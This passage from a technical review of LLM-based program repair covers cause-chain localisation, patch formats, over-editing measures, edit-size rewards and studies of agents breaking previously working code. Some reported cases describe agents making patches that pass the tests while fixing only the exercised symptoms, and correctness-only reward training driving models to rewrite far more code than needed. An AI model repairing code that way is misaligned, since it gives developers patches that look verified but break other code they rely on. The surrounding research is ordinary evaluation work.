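3. The multiplication code calls the subtraction code, which no passing run does (0.66).
4. The multiplication code uses a left-hand value that the program stored earlier (1.00).

The third item leads to the function with the mistake. The faulty line is missing from the chain because a passing test runs it too. That test calculates 1 − 0, which gives the right answer whether the program adds or subtracts. The perfect score of one item is a coincidence, because the left-hand side of the multiplication is a plain number in the failing test and a sum in the passing test. With so few tests, a high score is weak evidence that an item matters.

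### What cause chains add to repair

Smytzek and colleagues tested FORECAST on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, using five agents and two models. Three of the agents are new here. mini-SWE-agent has only ordinary terminal commands, SWE-agent has special commands for viewing and editing files, and RepairAgent states a hypothesis about the bug and runs tests to check it. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 27B, which has downloadable weights. These are the resolve rates without and with the cause chain:

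| Agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0% → 67.0% | 40.3% → 65.3% |
| SWE-agent | 53.3% → 71.3% | 23.0% → 54.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 59.7% → 70.0% | 44.3% → 64.3% |
| RepairAgent | 44.3% → 89.3% | 16.7% → 56.7% |
| Agentless | 29.0% → 56.7% | 31.7% → 40.0% |
| All five | 48.5% → 70.9% | 31.2% → 56.1% |

Every agent improved with both models, and all ten differences were statistically significant. Qwen3.5 with the chains resolved more issues than Claude Haiku 4.5 without them.

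These gains are large, but the chains contain information an agent would not normally have. FORECAST built them from the tests the developers wrote for the fix, which SWE-bench also uses to judge the patch. Three of the agents never saw these tests, so a chain could have helped them simply by revealing something about what the tests check.

RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover could run the developers' tests with or without a chain. They still improved when given one, so access to the tests does not explain the whole effect. (Because of that access, RepairAgent's 89.3% can't be compared with ordinary SWE-bench scores.) Replacing the chain with other information is a more direct way to check what explains the improvement.

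### Why a list of places is not enough

Smytzek and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent, with Qwen3.5, several alternatives to the chain. The last column shows how much of the full chain's gain each one kept:

| Added to the bug report | Issues resolved, out of 300 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118.0 (average of three runs) | 0% |
| The chain for a different issue | 119 | 1% |
| Only the locations in the chain | 125 | 9% |
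| The ten most suspicious functions in a statistical ranking | 126 | 10% |
| The chain in random order | 150 | 40% |
| The output of the failing tests | 150 | 40% |
| The full chain | 198.3 (average of three runs) | 100% |
| The full chain and the test output | 234 | 144% |

The locations-only version listed the same files, lines and functions as the full chain, with the same scores, but left out what happened there, such as which condition was false or which value the code used. Without those details, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. RepairAgent had a similar result, keeping 12% of the gain.

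This result suggests that a localisation step that passes on only a list of locations is of little use to an agent that can search the code itself. Shi and colleagues similarly found that agents almost always open a correct file anyway, and that lists of locations did not reliably help them repair more bugs. The step would probably be more useful if it also passed on the values and conditions that led it to those locations.

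Despite this result, a correct list of the lines to change might have helped much more than the chains did. The chains list places where the runs differed, which are often not the places that need to change. Only 55% of the chains included anything in a file that the developers had changed, and only 12% included a line in the part of the code that they had edited.

The chains were useful even when they pointed to the wrong files. With Qwen3.5, the resolve rate across the five agents rose by 26.6 percentage points when a chain included a file that the developers had changed, and by 22.8 points when it did not. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the gains were 23.7 and 20.7 points. So most of the benefit seems to come from understanding the failure, which helps the agent find the fault itself.

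The order of the items also matters, since shuffling them removed 60% of the gain. FORECAST normally joins the items with "LEADS TO", but replacing this with "THEN" made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to need the sequence of events but not the suggestion that each one caused the next.

The test output is the closest thing in the table to an ordinary error message. Adding it to the bug report led to 32 more resolved issues, a far larger gain than from either list of places. Adding the chain as well led to another 84, about as many as the chain added without the test output. The two therefore seem to overlap very little. The test output shows what the program should have done and where it failed, and the chain shows how the run got there.

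### What FORECAST requires

FORECAST needs a test that reproduces the failure to start, and many bug reports do not include one. A language model could write the test, but Smytzek and colleagues did not try this, and a test written from a vague report might produce a less useful chain. A program that has just crashed provides a failing run, but a new program may have few passing runs to compare with it.

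Building a chain took a median of 40 minutes of computing time per issue, and almost 11 hours in the slowest case. The agents then usually needed less work from the language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they used 60% fewer tokens per resolved issue. Whether this makes up for the computing time depends on how many repair attempts use the same chain.

The gains may also be smaller for stronger models. Both tested models ran without extended reasoning, and neither is among the strongest of late 2026. Stronger models might work out more of the chain themselves, although the SWE-FLUX results give some reason to doubt that they could do this by reading the code alone.

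A cause chain does not prove what caused the failure. In 91% of the chains, at least one item perfectly separated the failing runs from the passing ones. But the median issue had only one failing test, and a single failing run will differ from the passing ones in many ways unrelated to the bug.

To show that a difference caused the failure, someone would have to remove it and see whether the failure goes away. In the day-and-night program, this would mean pausing train.py after line 5, putting the correct arrays in `x` and `y`, and letting the program continue. If it then printed a loss of about 0.01, the wrong values must have caused the crash. FORECAST does not run such experiments, but the tools HealBench uses to pause and change a program could make them possible.

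## Making a correction no larger than the error requires

A targeted correction changes the fault and whatever has to change with it, and leaves everything else alone. It is not always the shortest patch that stops the crash. Of the three patches for the day-and-night program, the correct one is the longest. It replaces one line in train.py with two that read the dictionary by key, while the type check in model.py adds two lines and the tuple in data.py replaces one line with another. Adding `.values()` to the end of line 5 would also work and change less, but only while the dictionary has exactly two entries in the right order.

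### How models write patches

A model can return a patch in several formats, which differ in how much code the model could change by accident. In the simplest format, the model writes a complete new version of the file, and the repair system replaces the old file with it. The model can therefore introduce mistakes in lines it only meant to copy. This format is also slow for long files, because the model has to write out every line to change one.

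In a search-and-replace block, the model quotes the lines it wants to change and gives their replacement:

```
Filename: train.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
x, y = load_batch()
=======
batch = load_batch()
x, y = batch["x"], batch["y"]
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The system finds the text the model quoted from the file and replaces it, so nothing outside the quotation can change. But the quotation has to match the file exactly, and if the same text appears more than once, the system cannot determine which occurrence to replace.

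A unified diff, the format that git uses to display changes, marks each line to remove or add:

```
--- train.py
+++ train.py
@@ -2,5 +2,6 @@
 from data import load_batch
 from model import loss
 
-x, y = load_batch()
+batch = load_batch()
+x, y = batch["x"], batch["y"]
 print("training loss:", loss(x, y))
```

The line that starts with `@@` means five lines of the old file, starting at line 2, become six lines in the new one. The unmarked lines are context that helps place the change. One diff can cover several files, but the model has to count lines correctly, which models seemed to have difficulty with in RepoDebug.

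Blocks and diffs leave the lines that the model does not mention unchanged, but they do not limit the size of a patch. A block can quote an entire function, and a diff can remove every line in a file.

### Debugging in Paper2Code

*Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek et al., 2025) gives the debugging prompt for its system, PaperCoder. Like AutoP2C, PaperCoder turns machine-learning papers into repositories, but it does not separate localisation from correction. The model receives the code and the error messages and returns the changes directly. The prompt requires minimal fixes that preserve the intent of the code, and it forbids speculative edits. It also specifies a unified diff, but its example is a search-and-replace block that changes `model.predict(input_data)` to `model(input_data)`.

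Seo and colleagues debugged five PaperCoder repositories by hand to find out how close the code was to running. They changed between 0.29% and 2.02% of the lines in each. (The paper gives the average as 0.81%, but the five figures average 0.97%.) Many of the changes replaced outdated library calls or the names of old models. They also changed a learning rate in one configuration file from `1e-5` to `0.00001`. The usual Python library for reading such files treats `1e-5` as text, so the program probably had the same problem as train.py.

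A person needed to change only six lines in that repository, all in the configuration file. Seo and colleagues also had o4-mini debug it automatically, switching to GPT-5 when the same error persisted. This took at least 11 rounds. GPT-5.1 labelled several of the rounds as memory optimisation and one as an algorithmic refactor. The models were instructed to make minimal fixes but apparently changed far more than the person had needed to, although some of the memory savings may have been necessary on the available hardware.

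For ten other papers, automatic debugging changed 4.8% of the lines in PaperCoder's repositories and 23.1% of the lines in code written from the same papers in one pass. The difference is mostly due to length, since PaperCoder's repositories were about five times as long but had a similar number of changed lines (780, compared with 705). Code written from the papers' abstracts alone needed the fewest changes, 0.85%, presumably because it implemented so little. The share of lines that must change before a program runs is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

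### Measuring over-editing

Over-editing means changing more code than a correct repair needs. It is hard to measure on real bugs, because nobody knows for certain what the smallest correct repair is. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by inserting known errors into working code. They took 400 short Python functions, about 10 lines long on average, from a collection of programming tasks with tests. They made one or two small changes to each function, such as turning `<` into `<=` or making a loop run once too often, and kept the function only if its tests then failed. The smallest repair is to reverse those changes. In half the cases this means editing a single token (here a unit of Python code, such as a name, an operator or a bracket), and it never affects more than two lines.

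The model receives a description of the task and the faulty function, and returns the whole function. Zhu and colleagues then calculate the excess edit distance:

*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

*C* is the faulty function, *G* the minimal repair and *M* the model's repair. The distance *d* between two versions is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. If one token in a 100-token function is wrong, the minimal repair has a distance of 0.01 from the faulty function. If a model corrects that token and also adds 25 others, its repair has a distance of 26/125, or 0.208, so the excess over the minimal repair is about 0.20. Zhu and colleagues average the excess over only the repairs that pass the tests, so a model gets no credit for failing with a small edit.

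In the most extreme example reported, a function had an off-by-one error that changing one line would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to check the inputs, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests. Other models that reliably repaired this function had median repairs as small as two inserted lines, so the task did not require a rewrite.

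The excess was 0.195 on average across 50 combinations of model and settings. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the test with one clause added to the request, asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. The average excess fell to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points. These are the results for four of the models, all with reasoning turned on:

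| Model | Repairs that pass, without → with the clause | Excess distance, without → with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% → 93.0% | 0.075 → 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% → 87.7% | 0.145 → 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% → 83.3% | 0.299 → 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% → 81.0% | 0.395 → 0.226 |

GPT-5.4 repaired many more functions when asked to leave the rest of the code alone, so some of its extra changes had probably been introducing errors. However, the instruction removed only about a third of the average excess editing, and GPT-5.5 with the instruction still over-edited about twice as much as Claude Opus 4.7 without it.

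A large excess does not always mean that a repair is bad. One person examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternatives and 4 were unclear. But the measure agrees well with developers' preferences. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working patches, and when a majority found one patch easier to review, that patch had the lower excess in 94.8% of cases.

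Turning reasoning on had no consistent effect. It slightly reduced the excess for most models Zhu and colleagues compared in both modes, but not for Claude Opus 4.7, and it made GPT-5.5's code more complicated. Larger models did not reliably make smaller edits either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model, although larger models generally repaired more functions.

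The wording of the request mattered more. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions with Qwen3-14B, including one that told it to locate the bug before fixing it. That instruction reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.050 and gave the highest pass rate, 81.3% compared with 79.0% for the plain request. The difference in pass rate is only nine functions out of 400 and could be chance, but the drop in excess is large. Limiting the model to three changed lines reduced the excess further, to 0.024, with almost no change in the pass rate.

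### Changes that the tests do not detect

GPT-5.5 also sorted the 530 repairs with the highest excess, from five models, by what the extra changes did. Nearly two-thirds added checks or fallbacks that the task did not need, and about as many solved the task again in a different way. The 34.7% that changed what the function returned or its other effects are the most worrying in a program of several files. One function measured processor use and wrote each measurement to a file on its own line. GPT-5.5 corrected the errors but also made the function write all the measurements as a single list. The tests still passed, but any other file that read the measurements line by line would have stopped working.

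This is the same kind of mistake as changing `load_batch` to return a tuple. Zhu and colleagues can detect it only by reading the code, because their functions have no callers. Their results show that models change more than they need to, but not how often this breaks a real repository. The test may also overstate how much coding agents over-edit, because a model that has to return a whole function can rewrite it with no extra effort, while an agent that edits with search-and-replace blocks has to quote everything it changes.

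### Training models to make smaller edits

Training may be one cause of over-editing. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to repair code. The reward depended only on whether the repair was correct, so a correct repair received the same reward however much working code it rewrote. As training went on, the models repaired more programs but also rewrote more of each one.

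One of the test programs rounds a number to the nearest integer and should round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. In the faulty version, the functions for rounding up and down are swapped. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the whole program, and its new version rounds −14.5 to −14. A model trained to make small edits swapped the two functions back and changed nothing else.

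For the second model, Ke and colleagues used an edit-aware reward. The model attempts each repair several times. An incorrect attempt receives 0, and a correct one receives

reward = 1 − *β* × *P*

where *P* is between 0 and 1 and is higher for attempts that changed more lines than the other correct attempts. The penalty applies only if enough of the attempts are correct, so the model first learns to repair a program and then to repair it with fewer changes. In the best setting, at least 80% of the attempts had to be correct and *β* was 0.05. Even the largest correct repair therefore scored at least 0.95, far above any incorrect one.

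The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show how much a pass rate can hide. A repair counts as minimal if it is correct and makes no more line edits than the reference repair. (Verilog is a language for designing computer chips.)

| Reward used in training | Python, correct | Python, minimal | Verilog, correct | Verilog, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
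| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The two kinds of training look almost equally good when judged by pass rate alone. The Verilog result may be too favourable, because the test programs came from the same collection as the training programs and language models inserted the errors in both. The Python test is more independent, since people wrote its errors.

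Ke and colleagues also tried simply asking models for minimal changes. This helped Qwen2.5-Coder-7B only a little and lowered GPT-4's pass rate on Verilog from 69.5% to 56.0%. In Zhu and colleagues' study, however, asking for a small patch made most models more accurate.

Smaller edits can also make a rewrite faster. In speculative editing, the system drafts the next few tokens by copying the old code, and the model checks them all at once instead of generating them one by one. If the model changes a share *D* of the code and the system drafts *K* tokens at a time, the speed is proportional to (1 − (1 − *D*)^(*K*+1)) / *D*. With *K* = 10, changing 10% of the code instead of 40% should make the rewrite about 2.8 times as fast. The measured effects were much smaller. The edit-aware model was up to 15% faster than the original model, and the model trained only for correctness was up to 35% slower.

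Zhu and colleagues tested a harsher reward on Qwen3-4B. A failed repair scores −0.2 and a successful one scores 0.1 minus its excess distance, so a working repair with an excess distance above 0.3 scores less than a failure. On kinds of error absent from the training data, the model repaired 78.2% of the functions, with an excess distance of 0.050. With a reward for correctness alone, it repaired 73.5%, with an excess distance of 0.189.

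Training the model to imitate examples of minimal repairs worked badly. It then repaired 93.2% of the functions with familiar kinds of error but only 45.8% of those with new kinds, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. It had apparently learned to reverse particular errors rather than to preserve code. Reinforcement learning left the general score about the same. The model trained this way also made small edits when fixing real Java bugs, but it repaired only 7% of them, the same as without the training.

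Both studies test single functions, so neither shows that such training would help in a repository. Ke and colleagues expect it to, because models working on whole projects usually write patches instead of rewriting files. But a reward for small edits could make a model less likely to make necessary changes elsewhere.

### When the correct repair has to spread

Suppose the day-and-night program has to accept images from a new camera, whose brightness values run from 0 to 1023. The function `loss` always divides by 255, so the correct maximum has to be supplied to it. One way is to change the function's signature, the list of arguments it accepts, to `loss(x, y, max_value)`. Both train.py and evaluate.py then have to pass the new argument, or they will stop with a `TypeError`. With this signature, a correct repair changes three files, even though the mistake was on one line.

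A model trying to keep its patch small could write `max_value=255.0` in the signature instead. This default lets the old calls run unchanged, but they still divide by the wrong number, so the program prints a wrong loss without raising an error. Defaults often avoid breaking callers, but here every caller needs the new value.

Within one repository, a model can find a function's callers by searching for its name. Finding them is harder when they are in another repository. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CrossSWE*, collected 171 real changes that each required edits to at least two repositories. To confirm that all the edits were necessary, they ran the tests on every combination of old and new versions. For two repositories, they kept a task only if the tests passed when both had their new version and failed on the other three combinations.

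In one task, the login service oauth2-proxy and the network gateway Higress exchange cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in. The programs wrongly merged several cookies into one, so logins failed. To fix this, oauth2-proxy must keep the cookies as a list and Higress must send each item separately. Changing only one program leaves the two using different data formats, a mismatch much like the one between data.py and train.py.

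GPT-6.1 Sol did best, completing 58.5% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 50.3%. Chen and colleagues found that inconsistency between repositories was the largest class of failure for all five models they tested. This class includes mismatched interfaces and data formats, and the build errors they cause. It accounted for 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures and 29.2% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. Incomplete implementation was also common, accounting for about 25% to 29% of failures for three of the models.

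Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that coordinating the changes is a smaller part of the difficulty than these figures might imply. When they split the two-repository tasks so that the model had to change only one side, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 58.5% to 64.6%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 52.6% to 61.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol would have gained about 18 points instead of 6 if inconsistency had been the only obstacle in the failures they attributed to it and splitting the tasks had removed it. Some of those tasks were probably too hard for other reasons, and a model that changes only one side still has to match the other side's interface.

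CrossSWE is also a demanding and specialized test. Over half of its 171 tasks change more than ten files, and only 22 are mainly bug fixes. An ordinary change to a function's signature, with all the callers in one repository, should be much easier.

### How many errors remain when the location is known

If finding the fault were most of the work, a model that knew where it was should usually succeed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Localization*, tested this on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. They gave three repair systems the files and lines that the developers had changed, but not the new code. The systems were Agentless, KGCompass, which uses a graph of the repository, and ExpeRepair, which draws on records of earlier repairs. All three used DeepSeek-V3:

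| System | Finds the location itself | Given the correct location | Given the location, any of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 28.0% | 40.3% | 51.0% |
| KGCompass | 29.3% | 43.0% | 56.3% |
| ExpeRepair | 32.7% | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Being given the correct location helped every system, but 57% to 61% of the issues remained unrepaired. The last column is an upper limit because an issue counts as resolved if any of the ten patches passes. In practice, the system would have to choose the right patch without access to the benchmark's tests.

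The 12-point gain for Agentless is between the 8 and 28 points it gained from FORECAST's cause chains with two other models. This rough comparison gives no reason to think a correct list of lines would help much more than an explanation of how the failure happened.

How a system presents the location also affects whether the repair succeeds. When Zhao and colleagues gave all three systems the same final repair step, Agentless resolved 37.0% of the issues with the correct lines in its own prompt and 51.0% with the same lines in a standard prompt. Some of the failures in the table are therefore due to how these systems use a location. With ten attempts, Agentless improved from 51.0% to 60.7% when its prompt also included what KGCompass had found about the issue and the relevant functions, while meaningless text of the same length made no difference. Agentless resolved 60.0% of the issues when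 the prompt combined material from both of the other systems, but only 21.0% when the prompt contained similar but misleading material about a different issue in the same repository.

DeepSeek-V3 is a 2024 model, and current models would leave fewer issues unrepaired, but the remaining failures give some idea of what is difficult once the location is known. All three systems failed on 101 of the issues in all ten attempts. Zhao and colleagues used Agentless's logs to label these failures, and the most common problems were exceptions or wrong use of an interface, incomplete fixes, and missing imports or undefined names. SWE-bench Lite includes only issues that the developers fixed by changing a single file, so most of these patches were wrong or incomplete even though a correct repair did not require changes to other files.

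## Whether localising errors prevents side effects

Lin and colleagues separated localisation from correction in AutoP2C to keep changes small and reduce the risk of side effects. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Any edit can break code that already works.
2. A model that locates the error first will edit less code.
3. The less code a model edits, the less it breaks.

A model that never touches `loss` cannot introduce a mistake into it, and a developer can review a two-line patch more carefully than a rewritten file. But the damage an edit does depends on how much other code relies on the behaviour it changes, which the number of edited lines does not measure. In the day-and-night program, replacing one line of data.py so that `load_batch` returns a tuple breaks evaluate.py. A model could rewrite all of train.py and evaluate.py would still work, because nothing imports train.py.

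### How often agents break working code

On a single bug, strong agents rarely leave a program worse than they found it. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four agents 404 bugs, mostly in Java, whose fixes change at least two separate places in the code. The agents could run the project's tests while they worked. Nashid and colleagues then compared the number of failing tests before and after each patch, leaving out patches that did not compile:

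| Agent and model | Fewer tests fail | No change | More tests fail | Worst patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 80 more failures |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 90.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 47 more failures |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 40.9% | 11.3% | 488 more failures |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 31.6% | 58.1% | 10.4% | 543 more failures |

These are net figures, so a patch that repairs two tests and breaks two others counts as no change. The fourth column therefore somewhat understates the share of patches that break something, especially for the two weaker agents.

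Rare patches that break many tests account for most of the average damage. Qwen Code's patches added 1.5 failing tests on average, but about nine-tenths of that came from its single worst patch. One bad line can break hundreds of tests if it is in code that every test loads.

The agents that found the right files more often also did less harm, but they used stronger models, which could explain both. Of the two best agents, Claude Code repaired more bugs and did slightly less harm than Codex, although it changed every file in the developers' fix for only 66% of the bugs, compared with 75% for Codex.

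Even a small risk adds up when an agent keeps working on the same program. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, took 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 Python projects and asked ten agents to make them. Each request started a new conversation, with the code as the agent had left it. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour and everything that had worked before, but the agent never saw the results.

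On their first attempts, the ten agents broke a passing test in about 1,400 of 55,500 requests, or 2.5%. This is close to the rates for Claude Code and Codex above, although the two studies count differently and many of these requests were for new features. If breaks were independent, about 40% of 20-request chains would contain at least one. The measured average was 35%, ranging from 23% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 43% for Kimi K3.

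Cuadron and Gupta also had a language model label the cause of each failure. Breaking existing behaviour was the most common cause of a chain's first failure for every agent, at 37% to 55%. These labels are rough, since two models that labelled an earlier set of failures agreed on only 55% of them. The data on which tests broke is more certain because it comes from running the tests. An older test broke in 1,251 of the failures labelled as breaking existing behaviour, and in 1,111 of those, the broken tests included one for an earlier request in the same chain. The agents therefore mostly broke behaviour they had built themselves, in conversations they no longer had access to.

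In one chain of requests, GPT-5.6 added some decorators (Python functions that wrap other functions to change what they do) and was later asked to make them stackable. The agent checked the project's history for behaviour it had to preserve, saw that the decorators were only one commit old, and concluded that nothing depended on them yet. It redesigned them, and two tests from the earlier request failed. Better localisation would not have prevented this, because the agent was already editing the right code but misjudged which behaviour it had to preserve.

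### Whether localising first makes edits smaller

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, telling models to locate the bug before rewriting the whole function cut one model's unnecessary editing by more than half. Agents already search for the fault on their own, so they have less to gain from a separate localisation step.

Shi and colleagues compared where agents made their first edit with and without a list of suspicious locations. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna's first edit was in a file on LocAgent's list 96.0% of the time when the model had the list and 95.8% when it did not. Across nine combinations of model and localisation system on that benchmark, the list changed this share by −5.6 to +5.1 percentage points. The effect was larger on the Java bugs in Defects4J, where the share rose by 1.5 to 11.4 points. The effect on reading was more consistent. In all 18 combinations across the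 two benchmarks, agents with a list opened a file from the developers' fix sooner on average.

Telling an agent what it may edit seems to do more than telling it where the error probably is. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tested this on 40 tasks in a company's information system, which has more than 2,900 Java and XML files. Before the coding agent started, another agent drew up a "boundary contract" that sorted the relevant files into those the coding agent could edit, those it should only read, those the task required and those it had to leave alone. The contract was advice, and nothing stopped the agent from ignoring it. The same Codex-based agent did each task once with the contract and once without:

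| | Request only | Request and contract |
|---|---|---|
| Edits outside the expected files | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits left out | 62 | 34 |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 |
| Fully acceptable patches, out of 40 | 9 | 18 |

The agent made fewer stray edits and introduced fewer defects, as the argument for localisation predicts. But it also left out fewer necessary edits, which could explain the drop in defects just as well. A contract identifies the type of change and any tests the agent has to update, as well as the location.

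Eun and colleagues tried to rule out that the contract merely helped the agent find the right files. They compared the two versions of the agent on the 21 tasks where both had edited at least one of the same files. With the contract, stray edits fell from 29 to 9 and blocking defects from 19 to 11. This makes it less likely that finding files was the whole explanation, but the two versions could still have read and edited different files beyond those they shared.

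The study is weak evidence about side effects in particular. A language model drafted the assessment of each patch and a person corrected it, but nobody ran the project's full test suite. A blocking defect could also be either broken existing behaviour or a new feature that did not work, so not every blocking defect was a side effect.

### Whether smaller edits break less

Harmful patches do tend to be larger. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) found that, among patches for SWE-bench issues, those with security flaws changed more files than average. SWE-agent's flawed patches changed an average of 5.75 files, compared with 3.02 for all its patches. For Llama 3.3, the averages were 1.72 and 1.25. This may be partly because difficult issues require changes to more files and are also easier to get wrong. A patch can also add a security flaw without breaking anything that worked, so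 these figures don't directly measure side effects.

Small edits can still cause failures far from the code they change. *SWE-Hub* (Baidu's Qianfan team, 2026) deliberately creates such failures to train repair agents. One part of the system produces faults that involve several modules, such as a component that no longer provides what another relies on. The tuple in data.py is a small example of this. These artificial faults show that the problem is possible, but not how often agents cause it.

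Evidence from successive repairs suggests that editing too little may be a bigger problem than editing too much. For *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) collected 100 chains of three to five real bugs, with overlapping fixes within each chain. Seven models repaired an average of 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from code with the developers' own fixes for the earlier bugs, and 36.5% when it started from the code the model had left after its earlier repairs.

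To find out why, Jin, Tung and colleagues looked at 663 failures on later bugs when the models were working on their own code. In 318 of them, the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from the developers' code. Some of these 318 failures would be chance, since a model does not fix the same bug on every attempt, but the rest must come from the state of the code. In 40% of the 318, the new patch broke a test that had been passing.

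They then compared the earlier patches with the developers' fixes. Where they could trace a failure to one shared file, the earlier patch had left out an edit about nine times as often as it had made an extra one. Both kinds of mistake can be serious:

- In Amaranth, a library for designing hardware, the developers' fix changed four files. The agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those three files, and all eight of its tests failed.
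- In MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the developers' fix changed five files. The agent changed only the two that the issue mentioned. A test for a later bug then failed, even though the agent had made the right change to the file in question.

The nine-to-one ratio probably overstates how often the agents were at fault. It depends on the developers' fix being the right size, but developers often tidy up other code in the same change. An agent cannot infer those extra edits from the issue, and Jin, Tung and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements missing from the earlier issues.

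*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a similar case with a clearer cause. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made a change that passed the tests for its own task and the next one. But it had fixed only the symptoms that those tests exercised, and left undefined some names that the rest of the module needed. In a later task, eight of ten tests failed with a `NameError` in code unrelated to that task. The same agent completed the later task when it started from the developers' version.

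An incomplete patch of this kind is not strictly a side effect, because it may not break anything that worked before. But it shows the limits of judging a patch by its size. The MONAI patch would have looked safer to a reviewer than the developers' fix, but it caused a failure that the developers' fix did not.

### When the location is wrong

If a model is allowed to edit only the location it suspects, it cannot repair the error correctly when that location is wrong. In the day-and-night program, a model allowed to edit only model.py cannot make train.py read the dictionary by key.

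*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) tests language models on bugs introduced by earlier changes and attributes 44% of the failed repairs to misidentifying the cause. In one example, the program needed to flush its output instead of closing it. The failing test was called `leftInputUnclosed`, and the model either removed the line that closes the input or put a condition around it. The edit was small, but it changed a line that had nothing to do with the bug.

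An agent given the wrong locations for a bug can still recover if it is free to look elsewhere. Shi and colleagues read 40 repair attempts in which every suggested location was wrong. In 23, the agent kept its main edit in the suggested code, and nine of those patches passed. In the other 17, it edited different code, and 13 of those patches passed. The agents that edited different code may have had easier bugs, so the difference does not prove that doing so helped. But a system that forbade edits outside the suggested locations would have blocked those 13 repairs.

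A bad list can also lower the share of issues resolved by more than a good list raises it. When every location on OrcaLoca's list was wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 48.1% of the issues, compared with 60.4% of the same issues without a list. When the first location was right, it resolved 80.1% with the list and 79.2% without. The 12.3-point drop from wrong lists was one of the largest in the study.

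These results support treating a location as advice. Eun and colleagues also saw failures when a contract was too narrow. As a compromise, they suggest letting the agent ask another agent or a person to extend the boundary. The request would at least alert the developer that the repair is spreading.

### No direct test of the claim

A direct test would run the same agent on the same bugs, with and without telling it where each bug is, keep everything else the same, and count how many previously passing tests each patch broke. No published study appears to have done this, so the claim that localisation prevents side effects rests on indirect evidence.

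Shi and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of localisation, because they varied only the list of locations. In 18 comparisons, the list changed the share of bugs repaired by −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points. The share fell in 17 of them, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna the locations from the developers' fix raised its success rate by 0.8 to 4.6 points, depending on the benchmark and how precise the locations were.

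A patch that breaks a test in the benchmark's suite does not count as a repair, so these figures include side effects, although they do not count them separately. If side effects often spoiled otherwise good repairs, and correct locations prevented them, the success rate should have risen by more than a few points. The results do not show whether localisation reduces the damage from patches that fail anyway, which also matters if a developer accepts such a patch without running every test.

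Other experiments address the question less directly. Jin, Kuang and colleagues compared raw feedback with diagnosis, but they measured how much of a missing package a model could rebuild, not how much working code it broke. Zhao and colleagues use "regressions" to mean issues that a repair system resolved by itself but failed to resolve when given the correct location. KGCompass had 13 such regressions, and in nine of them it had already found at least one of the correct locations without help.

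The missing experiment would give an agent only the correct location of an error and count the tests its patch breaks. It should not be hard to run, since SWE-bench already checks every patch against the pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the patch and should still pass after it. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) has a suitable method. It adds ideal pieces of information to an agent's instructions, separately and in combination, to measure what each contributes. One of these is the full list of tests that must keep passing.

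### Tracing what depends on the edited code

Localisation traces a failure back to the code that caused it. To avoid side effects, an agent also needs to find everything that relies on the code it is about to change, which programmers call change impact analysis. For `load_batch`, this analysis would find train.py, evaluate.py and any tests that run them.

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that does this for coding agents. It parses a Python repository and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests exercise which code. It matches tests to code partly by name, so that test_data.py would go with data.py. When a file changes, the tool scores each test that might be affected:

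score = 0.7 × *w* + 0.3 × *c*

Here *w* depends on the kind of connection and *c* on its reliability. A test that directly exercises the changed code scores about 0.97, one that reaches it through other functions 0.66, and one that only imports the changed file 0.49. The agent gets the result as a text file listing the tests for each source file, along with 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair anything that fails.

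Alonso and colleagues tested the map on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model running on a home computer. They also tried instructions to write tests before changing the code, without a map:

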